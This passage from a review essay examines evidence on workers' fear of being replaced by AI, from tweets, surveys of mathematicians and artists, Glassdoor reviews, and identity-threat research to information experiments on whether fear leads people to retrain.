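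Fear may have jumped after each release and subsided before the next August, which a yearly poll can't detect. People may have got used to announcements, until tools appeared that could do much larger parts of their work. Or employers may have begun to influence fear more than AI companies did, if executives blamed layoffs on AI more often in the year before August 2026 than in the two years before that. The last explanation would be fairly easy to check, because layoff announcements have dates.

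### What tweets can show

Tweets also have dates, so they can show day-to-day changes. The two largest studies from the time of ChatGPT's release found more enthusiasm than fear.

In *Journalists, Emotions, and the Introduction of Generative AI Chatbots*, Lewis, Markowitz and Bunquin (2024) used a program to count emotional words in 959,380 tweets from 4,071 accounts of journalists at 18 American news outlets. The tweets ran from two months before the launch of ChatGPT to two months after it. Positive words became more common after the launch, while the frequency of negative words did not change significantly.

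This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the study reveals very little about how journalists felt about ChatGPT. They write for a living and might have felt threatened, but the researchers analysed all their tweets, not only those about AI. The earlier two months included Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, which alarmed many journalists, and the American midterm elections, while the later two included Christmas and New Year. The researchers adjusted for words such as "Christmas" and "church", but a tweet about a lovely week with the family need not contain either. A comparison with the same months a year earlier would have shown how much more cheerful journalists usually become in December. Lewis and colleagues claim only a correlation, and expect that negative feelings may come later, once newsrooms use the tools widely.

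*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) examines about three million tweets that named a generative AI tool, posted between January 2019 and March 2023. It infers users' occupations from their profiles and compares the mood of these tweets with that of each occupation's usual tweets. Most of the 30 occupations, including lawyers, were more positive than usual. Illustrators were by far the most negative, followed by others such as streamers, artists and writers. The illustrators' main complaint was that companies had trained image generators on their work without consent, which is a grievance about something already done as well as a reason to fear for the future.

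People in occupations with higher AI exposure also tended to be more positive. The correlation was 0.71 on one measure of exposure, but without the illustrators it fell to 0.47 and was no longer statistically significant. On another measure it was only 0.26. Miyazaki and colleagues suggest that familiarity may reduce fear. People who enjoy new technology may also be more likely to enter exposed occupations.

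For the 60 days before and the 60 days after each user first mentioned a generative AI tool, the study tracked the mood of that user's tweets that carried an AI hashtag. On average, the mood did not change. However, the comparison is timed to the first mention, not to the tool's release, and people who use such hashtags are often promoting something.

Tweets can show when a subject gets the attention of people in an occupation and what they complain about, but not how many of them are afraid. Tweets show what people choose to say in public, and those who name their occupation in their profile often use the account to find work, so they have reason not to sound frightened. Mood scores also can't separate anger from fear. A tweet by a programmer who marvels that ChatGPT has written his whole script counts as positive, whatever he thinks it means for his career.

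Anonymous employee reviews on Glassdoor are somewhat better evidence, because the writers have less to lose. 4 Corner Resources (2026), a staffing firm, reports that mentions of AI in these reviews more than tripled in the year to May 2026, and went from 55% positive to 53% negative. If every mention was either positive or negative, the negative share rose only from 45% to 53%. Fear of replacement was the most common complaint in the reviews that HRD's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative* describes, but it made up only 20% of critical comments. According to Allwork.Space, the most exposed workers were still somewhat more positive than some less exposed ones.

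### Young mathematicians in autumn 2026

Research mathematics has faced more AI announcements in a short time than most occupations. In February 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer, who considered mathematics "quite 'safe'" because he had not seen a language model produce a genuinely new idea. The blogger didn't disagree, but warned that this could change quickly and compared AI's ability at the time to that of an early-career graduate student.

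In May an AI model settled a well-known problem of Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI announced ten advances in mathematics and computer science in August, and an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, followed in September. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) lists these events as the background to its survey. The three researchers, who work in the mathematics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October.

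In a survey, 266 people answered a question about whether the probability of continuing in academic mathematics had increased or decreased "over the last couple of months", and 69.9% said it had decreased. Almost all replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 further problems, so the survey does not measure the reaction to that release, which was the largest.

The result suggests real alarm, but it is hard to say how much of it the announcements caused. Nobody had asked a similar group the same question a year earlier. Graduate students often become less sure of an academic career as they learn about the job market, and some would have reported a decrease in any autumn. If 40% would have done so anyway, only 30 of the 70 percentage points would need another explanation. The question doesn't mention AI, but it came in a survey about AI, directly after a question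 on whether AI had made respondents consider changing their plans. The percentage also doesn't show the size of the decrease, so a student whose estimate fell from 50% to 48% counts the same as one who has decided to leave.

Self-selection is another difficulty. The researchers spread the survey through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and worried people were probably more willing to fill it in. If they were twice as likely as others to respond, the true share of worried people would be about 54%, and if they were three times as likely, 44%. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey "an informal temperature check".

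The written comments show more about how the fear works. One respondent now leaves small details to AI and focuses on the overall structure of a problem, but expects AI to overtake them there too "in the next year or so". This person gets more done but is much more pessimistic, having coped with the last model by moving to work that the next one may take over, as the hypothesis predicts. Another respondent avoids well-known conjectures because an AI system might solve one after they had spent two months on it, and has already lost the motivation for at least two projects.

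Other comments fit less well. One respondent plans to ignore the matter for now but is prepared to change careers later. Another thinks many mathematicians "are grieving and adjusting" and will feel better with time, which would mean that coping does eventually catch up. Several said they couldn't predict the job market. The researchers published a random half of the comments, so these are not just the most dramatic ones, though respondents could choose whether to comment.

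Some of the worry was about employers. One respondent did not trust a university administrator to choose well between an AI budget of 2,000 and a postdoc costing 40,000 a year.

### When executives blame AI

Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, gave workers elsewhere a direct reason for this worry when he attributed the layoff of 40% of his staff to AI and predicted that other firms would come to "the same conclusion" and restructure similarly. *Fewer than 1 in 4 workers feel their job is safe* (Zillman, 2026) lists such warnings among the things that make workers' insecurity worse. Dorsey's prediction would raise the graphic designer's estimate of the chance that an employer acts on what AI can do.

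Melody Wilding, an executive coach whom Zillman interviewed, says that her clients' fears seem to spike when big companies announce layoffs. This is only her impression, and many of her clients work in technology, so such announcements concern them directly. Zillman also cites a global survey by the consulting firm Mercer, in which employees' concern about losing their job to AI rose from 28% in 2024 to 40% in 2026. The figures cover too long a period to show how much executives contributed to the rise.

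Firms sometimes blame AI for layoffs they make for other reasons, partly to please investors, and workers elsewhere can't easily tell whether a claim is true. If it is false, the layoff is no evidence that AI can replace them, but it is still evidence that firms are cutting jobs. A worker who believes the claim may therefore have good reason to feel less secure but misunderstand the cause. They may then respond by learning to use AI, which is a poor defence against an employer that is short of money.

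An employer's track record may also affect how employees react to its announcements. HR Dive describes a study that compared how much companies talk about AI with how much they have deployed. Employees' loss of trust depended on whether they could see the company following through.

### How to test the hypothesis

The closest thing to a proper test is a study by Wei Cai and three co-authors, summarised in Columbia Business School's *Mixed Signals* (2026). They examined large American companies before and after ChatGPT's release. In Glassdoor reviews, employees' approval of their chief executive and their view of the company's prospects fell significantly. Approval fell most among junior staff, and reviewers wrote more often about job insecurity. But firms with many white-collar workers also cut hiring after the release, with weekly job postings down by as much as 18.9% at the most exposed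 firms, so employees may have been reacting to the hiring cuts rather than to ChatGPT.

Researchers who study investors have better methods. Andrews and Farboodi measured the yields of American government bonds from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. They checked the results by leaving out some releases and by looking at other dates. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares releases by leading AI companies with less important ones. Over five days around a leading company's release, the shares most sensitive to AI gained 1.7% more than the least sensitive, and the response to the other releases was weaker. But much of the AI-sensitive shares' advantage built up in weeks without a major release, so investors did not learn about AI from announcements alone, and the same may be true of workers.

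A study of workers could borrow this design, but it would need its own data. Bond yields are available every day, while Gallup asks its question once a year and Hartley and colleagues ran their survey every quarter. Researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions every week. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a study of Latin American surveys, shows why the wording matters. Agreement was unusually high in 2018, when the question also covered the risk to the respondent's family. Researchers should ask separately about threat and coping, and record whether people had heard of a release, tried the tool, or seen news of layoffs.

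They would also need to fix the window in advance, for example from two weeks before each release to four weeks after it. Otherwise they could pick whichever dates showed the largest jump. The window should open before the release because news gets out early. In the bond study, yields seem to have begun moving before the releases, when outside experts already had access to at least some of the models.

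Finally, they would need a comparison group with less exposure to AI, so that they could subtract that group's change, as Hartley and colleagues did with job postings. If paralegals' average perceived risk rose by five points around a release and dental hygienists' by two, the extra effect on paralegals would be three points. But hygienists read the news too, and if the release frightened everyone equally, the estimated effect would be zero.

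Such a study would not need to be very large. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the same person's answers before and after a release correlate at 0.8, about 280 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect. With new respondents in every interview round, each group would need about 1,400 people per round, because differences between individuals would hide much of the change. A single release could still coincide with a large layoff, so the researchers would have to repeat the comparison over many releases, including minor ones that should not cause fear.

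## What the fear does to professional identity and conduct at work

Perceived risk refers only to losing a job. But even for people who keep their jobs, AI can change the work so much that it no longer supports their professional identity, the part of their self-understanding based on their occupation and expertise. Software engineers and artists have described this kind of loss in detail. Researchers know less about how fear of replacement affects people's effort and health, because most of them have compared different people at a single point in time.

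### Identity threat

Petriglieri (2011), in *Under Threat*, defines identity threat as an experience that a person takes as a sign of possible harm to the value, meaning or enactment of an identity. Value is how highly the person and others regard the identity, meaning is what people associate with it, and enactment is the chance to practise it.

Suppose a woman illustrates children's books. AI harms the value of her professional identity if readers look at her pictures mainly to find out whether a machine made them. It harms the identity's meaning if "illustrator" comes to stand for someone who types descriptions and picks the best result. It harms its enactment if her publisher stops asking her to draw and sends her generated pictures to correct. All three can happen while she keeps her title, salary and desk. She could also lose her job and keep her identity as an illustrator intact, for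 example by finding another publisher within a month.

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026. One said that people online now look at art more to check it for AI than to enjoy it. Another had seen artists falsely accused of using AI, and now records the making of most works as proof that they are not AI-generated. A 3D artist who does not use image generators has had to work from AI pictures that clients supplied.

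Identity threat, like stress in general, depends on how a person appraises an event. George Mason University's *What happens when you can't be yourself at work* (2023) describes a scale for measuring this threat. The scale's developer stresses that people who share an identity can react quite differently to the same conditions.

Software engineers' work has changed especially fast. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) cites a study that followed professional developers over time, in which 82% spent less time writing code and the work shifted towards directing, evaluating and correcting what AI produces. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported talking to colleagues less often, concentrating deeply less often and feeling less in control of the code when they program with AI. According to that study, many developers are likely to welcome the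 change, but those who love the job for the concentration or the conversation may become disenchanted.

Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began introducing AI. Although hardly any of them opposed AI, they described a disrupted sense of craft, less meaning in their work, and anxiety about answering for code they had not written. The company had pushed AI use hard, appointing "AI ambassadors" and giving staff a "maturity model" for assessing their own use, so part of the strain may come from the campaign rather than the technology. Interviews at one firm can show that people who keep their jobs experience such losses, but not how common these losses are.

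Huang (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99, and found more positive results. The developers enjoyed working with AI agents and kept control of the software's design. But that was in 2025, and developers may find it harder to feel in control when the tool writes most of their code, as Amy Surrett's now does.

### How people respond

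Petriglieri distinguishes between responses that protect a threatened identity and responses that change it. People protect an identity by discrediting whatever threatens it, stressing what is special about it, or hiding it from those who might look down on it. They change it by giving it a new meaning, caring less about it, or giving it up.

Most of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed defend the old identity. Of those who answered, 85% never use generative AI in their work and 92% strongly dislike it. Some choose clients who reject AI, and one gave up Adobe's software altogether. Refusing AI can pay, as it did for an illustrator and printmaker who said the spread of AI images had brought in more customers, who turned out to care about handmade things. Refusing is harder for employees, since the artists whose superiors encouraged AI tended to be formally employed.

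Denial is another defence. *Workplace automation*, from the French business school IÉSEG, summarises research that Frank Goethals and Jennifer Ziegelmayer published in 2022. The employees they interviewed generally thought that other roles were more at risk than their own, or that they were safer than other people in the same role. In an experiment, the threat of automation at first lowered people's self-esteem and made them more anxious, but the effect soon faded as they convinced themselves that nobody could automate their job. This supports the suspicion that wishful thinking partly explains why people fear more for jobs in general than for their own. However, such reassurance was easier to believe before ChatGPT.

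An illustrator who now works among engineers might hide her professional identity by not mentioning that she prefers to draw by hand. Other professionals hide their use of AI so that colleagues won't see them differently.

People who redefine their professional identity often say that they now direct and check the work. Jason Young did something similar when he decided that his job had always been to understand the problem. *Where Does the Human End?* (2026) follows Chinese digital painters over five years and shows that, besides describing themselves differently, they have to decide which steps to hand to AI and which to claim as their own, and revisit that decision as the tools change.

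The new meaning workers find in a part of their job that AI cannot do lasts only until AI can do it. Anthropic (2025), in a study of 1,250 professionals, quotes a trucking dispatcher who concentrates on personal contact because AI cannot offer it, but doubts that anyone will need it in the long run. Some of the young mathematicians surveyed in autumn 2026 were in the same position.

Other workers decide to leave their occupation. An interpreter in Anthropic's study expected AI to replace most interpreters and was already preparing for a different trade. A costume designer in the artists' survey was planning a doctorate in a subject unrelated to art. Professional identity outlasts the job, and a former interpreter may still think of herself as one for years.

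*Exploring the social identity threat response framework* tested Petriglieri's scheme on written accounts of identity threats from 224 people and analysed 84 of the accounts in depth. The accounts broadly supported the scheme but contained three responses that it lacks: taking constructive action, ignoring the threat and seeking help. Upskilling would count as constructive action, though workers can use it either to keep their professional identity or to change it. One translator may learn an AI tool to get through manuals faster and have more time for novels, while another may learn it to stop translating and become an editor of machine output.

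### Whether AI complements, replaces or creates tasks

Selenko, Bankins and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, argue that AI's effect on identity depends on whether it complements a person's tasks, replaces them or creates new ones. A loan consultant who is proud of deciding on loans worth millions loses the task that made her an expert when management gives these decisions to an algorithm that nobody can follow. A surgeon becomes better at the task he already identifies with when he gets a system that analyses video during an operation, which shortens the surgery and improves the results.

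The change in tasks matters because people get more than pay from their work, such as self-esteem, a sense of belonging, and a stable sense of who they are. If AI takes these away, people feel threatened and try to protect their old identity. If it brings them closer to the professional they would like to be, their identity can expand to include working with AI. Replacement is therefore not always a threat. Someone who became a doctor to talk to patients may be delighted to lose the paperwork. Some people avoid new tasks and mourn the old ones, while others grow into the new ones, especially if they have somewhere safe to learn. A radiologist, for example, might come to see herself as an information specialist.

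According to Selenko and colleagues, workers adapt more easily to AI if their employer introduces it gradually and gives them a say in the change, and if their colleagues accept the new way of working as proper professional conduct. Employers should introduce AI first in tasks that matter little to workers' identity.

Selenko and colleagues also cite research in which senior experts felt more threatened by the replacement of their tasks than beginners did, perhaps because they have spent more years acquiring the skill. But payroll records suggest that beginners are the ones who have trouble finding work in exposed occupations. AI may therefore pose the greatest risk to the jobs of beginners and to the professional identity of senior experts. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026) cites interviews with 11 software engineers at one company, in which seniority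 also influenced how they adjusted their professional identity to AI. It suggests that a person's role, such as developer or tester, may matter too.

The article proposes a framework but does not test it. One difficulty in testing it is deciding in advance whether a tool complements a person's work or replaces it. Claude Code replaces Surrett's coding but complements her work building software for clients. Whether it counts as a replacement or a complement depends on what she considers her real work, which is the identity the framework is meant to help explain. If researchers classify the tool only after they know how she feels about it, no result could disprove the framework. Before the tool arrives, they would have to ask workers which tasks they value, and then check afterwards whether those who lose these tasks feel the most threatened.

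The framework also assumes narrow AI, such as a program that only assesses job applications. Today's general models can do several of a worker's tasks at once, including the one the worker has just moved to. It is therefore much harder for an employer than it was in 2022 to introduce AI gradually and limit it to unimportant tasks.

### Creatives and scientists

Anthropic's study offers a rough check on this account. Claude interviewed 1,000 people from a general mix of occupations, 125 creative professionals (about half of them writers) and 125 scientists, for 10 to 15 minutes each.

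In the general sample, 55% expressed anxiety about AI's impact on their future, while 41% felt secure and believed that nothing could replace human skills. Among the anxious, a quarter protected their professional identity by setting limits on their use of AI, like an educator who always writes their own lesson plans. Another quarter had changed their identity by changing their role, for instance by specialising. Almost half of the interviewees (48%) had considered moving towards managing AI systems. Only 8% were anxious and had no clear plan.

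Of the 125 creatives interviewed, 97% said that AI saved them time, but they often expressed economic anxiety. One voice actor said that parts of the trade had "essentially died". All of the creatives wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many admitted that the AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas.

The scientists worried much less. They used AI to review literature, write code and draft papers, but did not trust it to come up with hypotheses or run experiments. Selenko and colleagues would predict this difference, because AI was already doing work central to being an artist but only peripheral parts of a scientist's work. If that is why the scientists were calm, their calm was bound to be temporary, and most of the mathematicians surveyed less than a year later had lost it. The way people are paid may also explain the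 difference. Many creatives sell their work one commission at a time, so a cheaper competitor costs them money within weeks, whereas a chemist on a salary would feel the effect much later.

An AI that Anthropic makes and sells conducted the interviews in this study. People who detest AI are unlikely to volunteer for a conversation with one. Some participants may have been polite about AI, while others may have been franker than they would have been with a person. Anthropic also used AI to identify and count the themes in the transcripts, so the percentages depend on how well it did this. But the company has published the transcripts, so readers can check the figures.

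The choice of participants matters at least as much. Ninety-seven per cent of the creatives in Anthropic's sample said that AI saved them time, while 85% of the artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey never use it. Anthropic recruited on platforms for online work and asked people how they use AI. Jiang, who is also a professional illustrator, recruited at an artists' convention, through trusted artists and on social media, for a survey about AI's effects on their careers. These methods favoured AI users in the first sample and non-users in the second. Artists as a whole probably lie somewhere between the two, but neither sample shows where.

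People may also overstate their own part when they describe how they use AI. In the interviews, 65% said that AI mainly assisted them and 35% that it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude, the two kinds of use were about equally common. The difference could arise because interviewees were defending their professional identity, because they were different people from the users in the records, or because users rework Claude's answers after the conversation ends.

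### Being seen to rely on AI

In the general sample, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work, and some of the interviewees clearly suffered from it. A fact-checker who tells nobody about their own methods kept quiet when a colleague professed to hate AI. Among the creatives, 70% mentioned trying to manage what their peers thought of their AI use. In the artists' survey, a scientific illustrator said that art directors would immediately blacklist anyone they caught using AI. Yet about a third of those artists had superiors or clients who encouraged AI, so an illustrator may use it to please her boss while hiding it from her peers.

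In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) measured how this concern affects people's work. He hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. An evaluator would help decide who got a second job at double the pay. Some workers, chosen at random, knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy. Others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

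Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when nobody could see their reliance on AI, and in 26.2% when the evaluator could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They could not hide their reliance, so they reduced it, even though Almog had told them that the evaluator would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be in the same task with the same AI. He also told a further group that the evaluator knew of their good record on the platform, but this did not help.

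To find out what the workers feared, Almog let them choose which quality their public feedback would emphasise: effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. When the feedback would also show how much they had used AI, more than twice as many chose confidence as when it would not. Their fear of looking unsure of themselves had some basis. When some of them later rated other workers, they penalised three additional uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on picking an accurate partner.

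Almog thinks the effect would be larger in ordinary workplaces, where people know less about how others judge them. That seems likely for doctors or lawyers, whose standing depends on their judgement, but the effect could also reverse in a company that rewards staff for using AI. Participants sorted images for half an hour rather than doing their own jobs, so the experiment shows that people protect their reputation for good judgement, not that they were afraid of being replaced.

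### Status and attachment to work

Concern for one's standing also appears in *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), a survey of what people value in their jobs. It covered 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, an AI developer that supported the survey.

Among white-collar workers, 40% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Part of this gap comes from India, where respondents were unusually worried about automation. The Indian sample came from an online panel and was 84% white-collar, so Indians make up roughly a third of the white-collar group but only about a sixth of the manual and service group.

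Jacobs sorted workers by what they valued most in a job. A third valued the work for its own sake, 26% the pay and benefits, 23% the company of others, and 17% status. Those who valued status or the company of others saw the greatest threat to their own jobs, while those who worked for pay worried more about society. Perhaps status is more fragile than love of the work because it depends on other people's opinion, which can change as soon as a machine does the same work. But Jacobs measured the desire for status with a single question, and over a third of the status-driven workers were Indian, though he reports that his main patterns also hold in the three Western countries alone.

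He then asked people what share of their salary they would want as a guaranteed income for giving up their job. A fifth refused even 120%. Among those who accepted an offer, status-driven workers settled for a median of 60%, and people who valued the work itself wanted 80%. So status-driven workers were among the most afraid of losing their jobs and also the most willing to give them up for money. This may be because a person can gain status in many occupations, while someone who loves translating can get that satisfaction only from translating. Most of the status-driven workers (55%) said they would use the freedom to start a business or look for another job.

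Workers who thought AI more likely to take their job also asked for a smaller guaranteed income in exchange for leaving it. The reason may be financial rather than psychological, since someone who expects to lose their salary anyway has more to gain from a guaranteed income. But the difference was larger among people who valued the work itself. For each standard deviation increase in perceived threat, they asked for 3.4 percentage points less of their salary, compared with 2.1 for people who worked for pay. Some people who love their work may be protecting themselves by caring less about it, a response Petriglieri describes. Jacobs points out that the data cannot show whether the fear or the detachment came first.

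### Engagement and the wish to quit

If fear makes people care less about their work, it should also affect how they do it. *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation* (Yamada, Kursim and colleagues, 2026), a Keio University study, looked for this effect in a December 2025 to February 2026 survey of 9,117 employed Japanese people who had used AI. About 17% agreed, at least somewhat, that they were anxious about AI replacing them in their job.

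A simple comparison of anxious and calm workers would prove little. A pessimist may report both more fear and less enjoyment of work, and a bad manager can cause both. Yamada and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes people's fear but affects their engagement in no other way. Their choice was the exposure of each worker's type of job to generative AI, as scored by the International Labour Organization. If the assumption holds, the effect of fear follows from two comparisons between more and less exposed workers:

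effect of fear on engagement = difference in engagement ÷ difference in fear

In the simpler of the study's two models, an exposure score 0.1 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, is associated with 0.079 points more fear on a seven-point scale and 0.166 points less engagement on a scale from 3 to 12. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a loss of 2.1 points of engagement for each point of fear. Workers' sense that their job was meaningful fell as well. Both results also appear in the main model and when the researchers replaced the exposure score with a Japanese index of automation risk.

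The result depends on the assumption that exposure to AI affects engagement only through fear, which is doubtful. Clerical jobs are highly exposed, and many of them may have been less engaging than others long before ChatGPT. Yamada and colleagues reply that the exposure score measures what AI could technically do, not anyone's state of mind, and they adjust for education, income, type of employment and company size. But they could not adjust for occupation. A secretary and a nurse with the same education and income can differ in engagement for many reasons unrelated to AI, and the formula attributes the whole difference to fear.

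The size of the estimate suggests that this has happened. If each point of fear lowers engagement by 2.1 points, moving from the lowest level of fear to the highest would lower engagement by 12.7 points, which is more than the nine points the scale spans. The effect may vary with the level of fear, but an estimate this large is what one would expect if exposed jobs were simply duller.

The other results depend on the method. In the main model, fear makes people more inclined to quit but has no effect on "quiet quitting", doing no more than the job requires. In the simpler model, fear affects quiet quitting but not the inclination to quit. With the exposure score, psychological distress rises with fear only among workers aged 35 and under and among the self-employed, but when the Japanese index replaces that score, it rises across the whole sample.

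Fear makes younger and older workers more inclined to quit, but makes those between 36 and 55 less inclined to. Yamada and colleagues attribute this to Japanese employers rewarding long service, which gives mid-career workers the most to lose by moving. This is plausible, but such a sharp reversal between neighbouring age groups can also indicate an unstable model. The finding that fear makes the self-employed more engaged deserves no weight, because exposure did not predict fear in that part of the analysis.

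The study shows that Japanese workers in more exposed jobs are less engaged and find their work less meaningful, but it does not convincingly show that fear is the reason. Data on engagement in the same occupations before 2022 would help, as would a panel that follows the same workers over time, as Gallup's does for engagement and burnout.

### A proposed diagnosis

Evidence on health is weaker still. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI's dangers at work, reports that fear of displacement is associated with anxiety and depression. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, treats this fear as a threat to identity and self-worth as well as to income. But depression may also cause the fear, by making people more pessimistic about their prospects.

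In *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)*, University of Florida researchers McNamara and Thornton (2025) propose a name for an intense and persistent fear of losing one's job or becoming obsolete because of AI, often severe enough to disrupt a person's life. Patients might complain of insomnia, hopelessness or confusion about who they are without their work. The paper contains no patient data, and McNamara and Thornton state that AI replacement dysfunction is not a formal diagnosis in the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders. The University of Florida nevertheless announced in *UF researchers identify mental health effects of AI-driven job insecurity* (2026) that the article "establishes" the condition. Cureus, which published the article, calls it a proposed framework for which McNamara still hopes to gather evidence.

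McNamara and Thornton also offer an unvalidated questionnaire with five statements, each scored from 0 to 4, and suggest that a total of 10 or more may call for a closer look. One statement is about worrying that AI will replace the respondent's job or profession, and another is about feeling that their skills are becoming obsolete. A voice actor whose part of the trade has collapsed could give both the top score because they are true. Two more points for sometimes avoiding news about AI would bring the total to 10, even if the actor sleeps well and has already enrolled on a course.

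It is reasonable for doctors to ask patients about AI, because a doctor who treats insomnia without asking about work may miss its cause. But psychiatrists already diagnose excessive distress after an identifiable event as adjustment disorder, and the treatments McNamara and Thornton recommend, such as cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, are standard. To justify a new diagnosis, they would have to show that distress about AI takes a different course from distress about any other threat to a job, or needs different treatment.

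Their definition also covers both people who fear losing their job and people who have lost it. *Psychological impacts of AI-induced job displacement among Indian IT professionals* found shock, loss of trust and identity crises among those who had lost their jobs. People in that position need an income and a new occupation. Those who are still employed may first need a realistic estimate of the risk and time to decide how to respond.

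## Whether fear leads people to retrain

A worker who fears replacement can take a course, move to another occupation or carry on as before. Economists treat this choice as a comparison of costs and benefits. Training pays if

(p0 − p1) × L + g > c

Here p0 is the worker's perceived risk of losing the job if they don't train, and p1 is the perceived risk if they do. L is what losing the job would cost them, g is any wage gain from the training, and c is the cost of the training, including the worker's time.

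Suppose a paralegal would be $60,000 worse off if she lost her job. She could take a $5,000 course on supervising automated contract review, but she doesn't expect it to raise her pay.

| The paralegal's state of mind | p0 | p1 | Benefit of the course | Does she take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | 5% | $3,000 | No |
| Afraid, but trusts the course | 20% | 5% | $9,000 | Yes |
| Afraid, and doubts the course | 20% | 18% | $1,200 | No |

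Fear leads people to retrain only if they believe that training will protect them. In the last row, the worker is twice as afraid as in the first but has less reason to train, because the news that frightened her also convinced her that AI will soon supervise itself.

The course could also protect her by reducing the cost of losing her job. If it left her risk at 20% but halved that cost by helping her find another job sooner, it would be worth 20% × $30,000, or $6,000, and she would take it. With reskilling, p1 is the risk in the new occupation, so a worker who thinks all office jobs are equally at risk would not expect to be safer by moving from one to another.

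Few people do this sum, but it shows which beliefs matter. Surveys often ask about p0 and hardly ever about p1.

### Telling German workers about their tasks

Workers who fear automation may differ from those who don't in other ways, so researchers have used information experiments like that of Arntz and colleagues. In *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) ran one with 3,012 German workers in May and June 2022. A randomly chosen group read what percentage of their occupation's core tasks machines could already do. The figures ranged from zero for social work to 100% for some administrative jobs. They came from the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency, whose experts had judged each task by the technology of 2019.

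About two-thirds of respondents underestimated the share of their occupation's core tasks that machines could do. In occupations where that share was at least half, the median guess was 30% and the median expert figure was 75%. Workers in these occupations who saw the expert figure became more concerned about their professional future, by 0.16 standard deviations, and more willing to train.

| Outcome | Average without the information | Effect on all workers | Effect where machines could do at least half the tasks | Effect on the others |
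|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of upskilling (a course of at least 120 hours) within two years | 40.7% | +2.3 points | +4.6 points | −0.1 points |
| Chance of reskilling within two years | 27.1% | +3.4 points | +5.2 points | +1.5 points |
| Share of wages they would give up during a course | 9.6% | +1.3 points | +2.6 points | −0.1 points |

The evidence for effects in highly automatable occupations is solid. After the researchers adjust for having tested several outcomes, the average effect on upskilling is borderline significant, and the difference between the two groups of occupations is no longer statistically significant.

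It is less clear that fear caused the change. Among people in highly automatable occupations, the information raised concern and the expectation of doing different work in future by the same amount, 0.16 standard deviations. Someone who expects new tasks has a reason to take a course even if she feels her job is safe.

The information had no significant effect on plans for upskilling or reskilling among people qualified to enter university, but raised both by more than four points among the rest. In 2022, educated people tended to have jobs that the experts considered hard to automate, so the figures gave many of them little reason to worry. They might react quite differently to a score that took account of language models.

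Lergetporer and colleagues also asked people which occupation they would choose if they had to reskill. In the uninformed group, machines could do an average of 44% of the core tasks in the chosen occupation, not much less than the 51% in respondents' current occupations. People who were told the percentage for their own occupation did not choose safer occupations. They were not told it for any other occupation, so they had more reason to leave their own but knew no more about which others were safer.

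### Telling American workers about their colleagues' fears

Golin and Rauh (2022) found a different result in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, which surveyed 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 in March and April 2022. On average, these workers saw a 35% chance that automation, robots and AI would take their job, or stop them finding one, within ten years.

About half of the respondents then saw how people in their occupation had rated the same risk in a 2020 survey. This rating appeared next to their own, with the difference in red if the others had rated the risk higher and in green if they had rated it lower. Some respondents read that the rating reflected the opinion of people like them, and others that it came from expert economists at the University of Oxford, who had in fact only analysed the workers' answers.

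The figures did not change how likely people thought they were to reskill or switch occupations, even when the figure was at least 50 points above their own. A gap that large did raise their stated likelihood of joining a union by 9.3 points. It also seems to have raised support for public spending on adult training by nearly ten points, though this estimate is imprecise.

Joining a union was a sensible response if the workers doubted that training would help. Membership costs much less than a course, and a union can make it harder for an employer to dismiss people whether or not they have learned new skills.

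In the group that received no information, more fearful workers were much more inclined to reskill, switch occupations or join a union. On a combined measure of all three, those most afraid scored about one standard deviation higher than those with no fear. Without an experiment, this correlation can't show whether fear makes people retrain, because people who dislike their occupation may expect it to disappear and also plan to leave it simply because they dislike it.

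### Why the two experiments disagree

Prior beliefs are a more promising explanation for the difference than timing, since both surveys took place in the spring of 2022. Most Germans in highly automatable occupations learned that their risk was higher than they had thought. The figures the Americans saw were on average only 2.4 points above their own estimates, and nearly half of them saw a figure below their estimate. Such a mixture would probably have little effect on average.

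This doesn't explain why very bad news had no effect. Given the margin of error, a figure 50 points above a worker's own could have raised the combined measure by at most about 0.1 standard deviations. The effect on upskilling in highly automatable German occupations was roughly 0.15.

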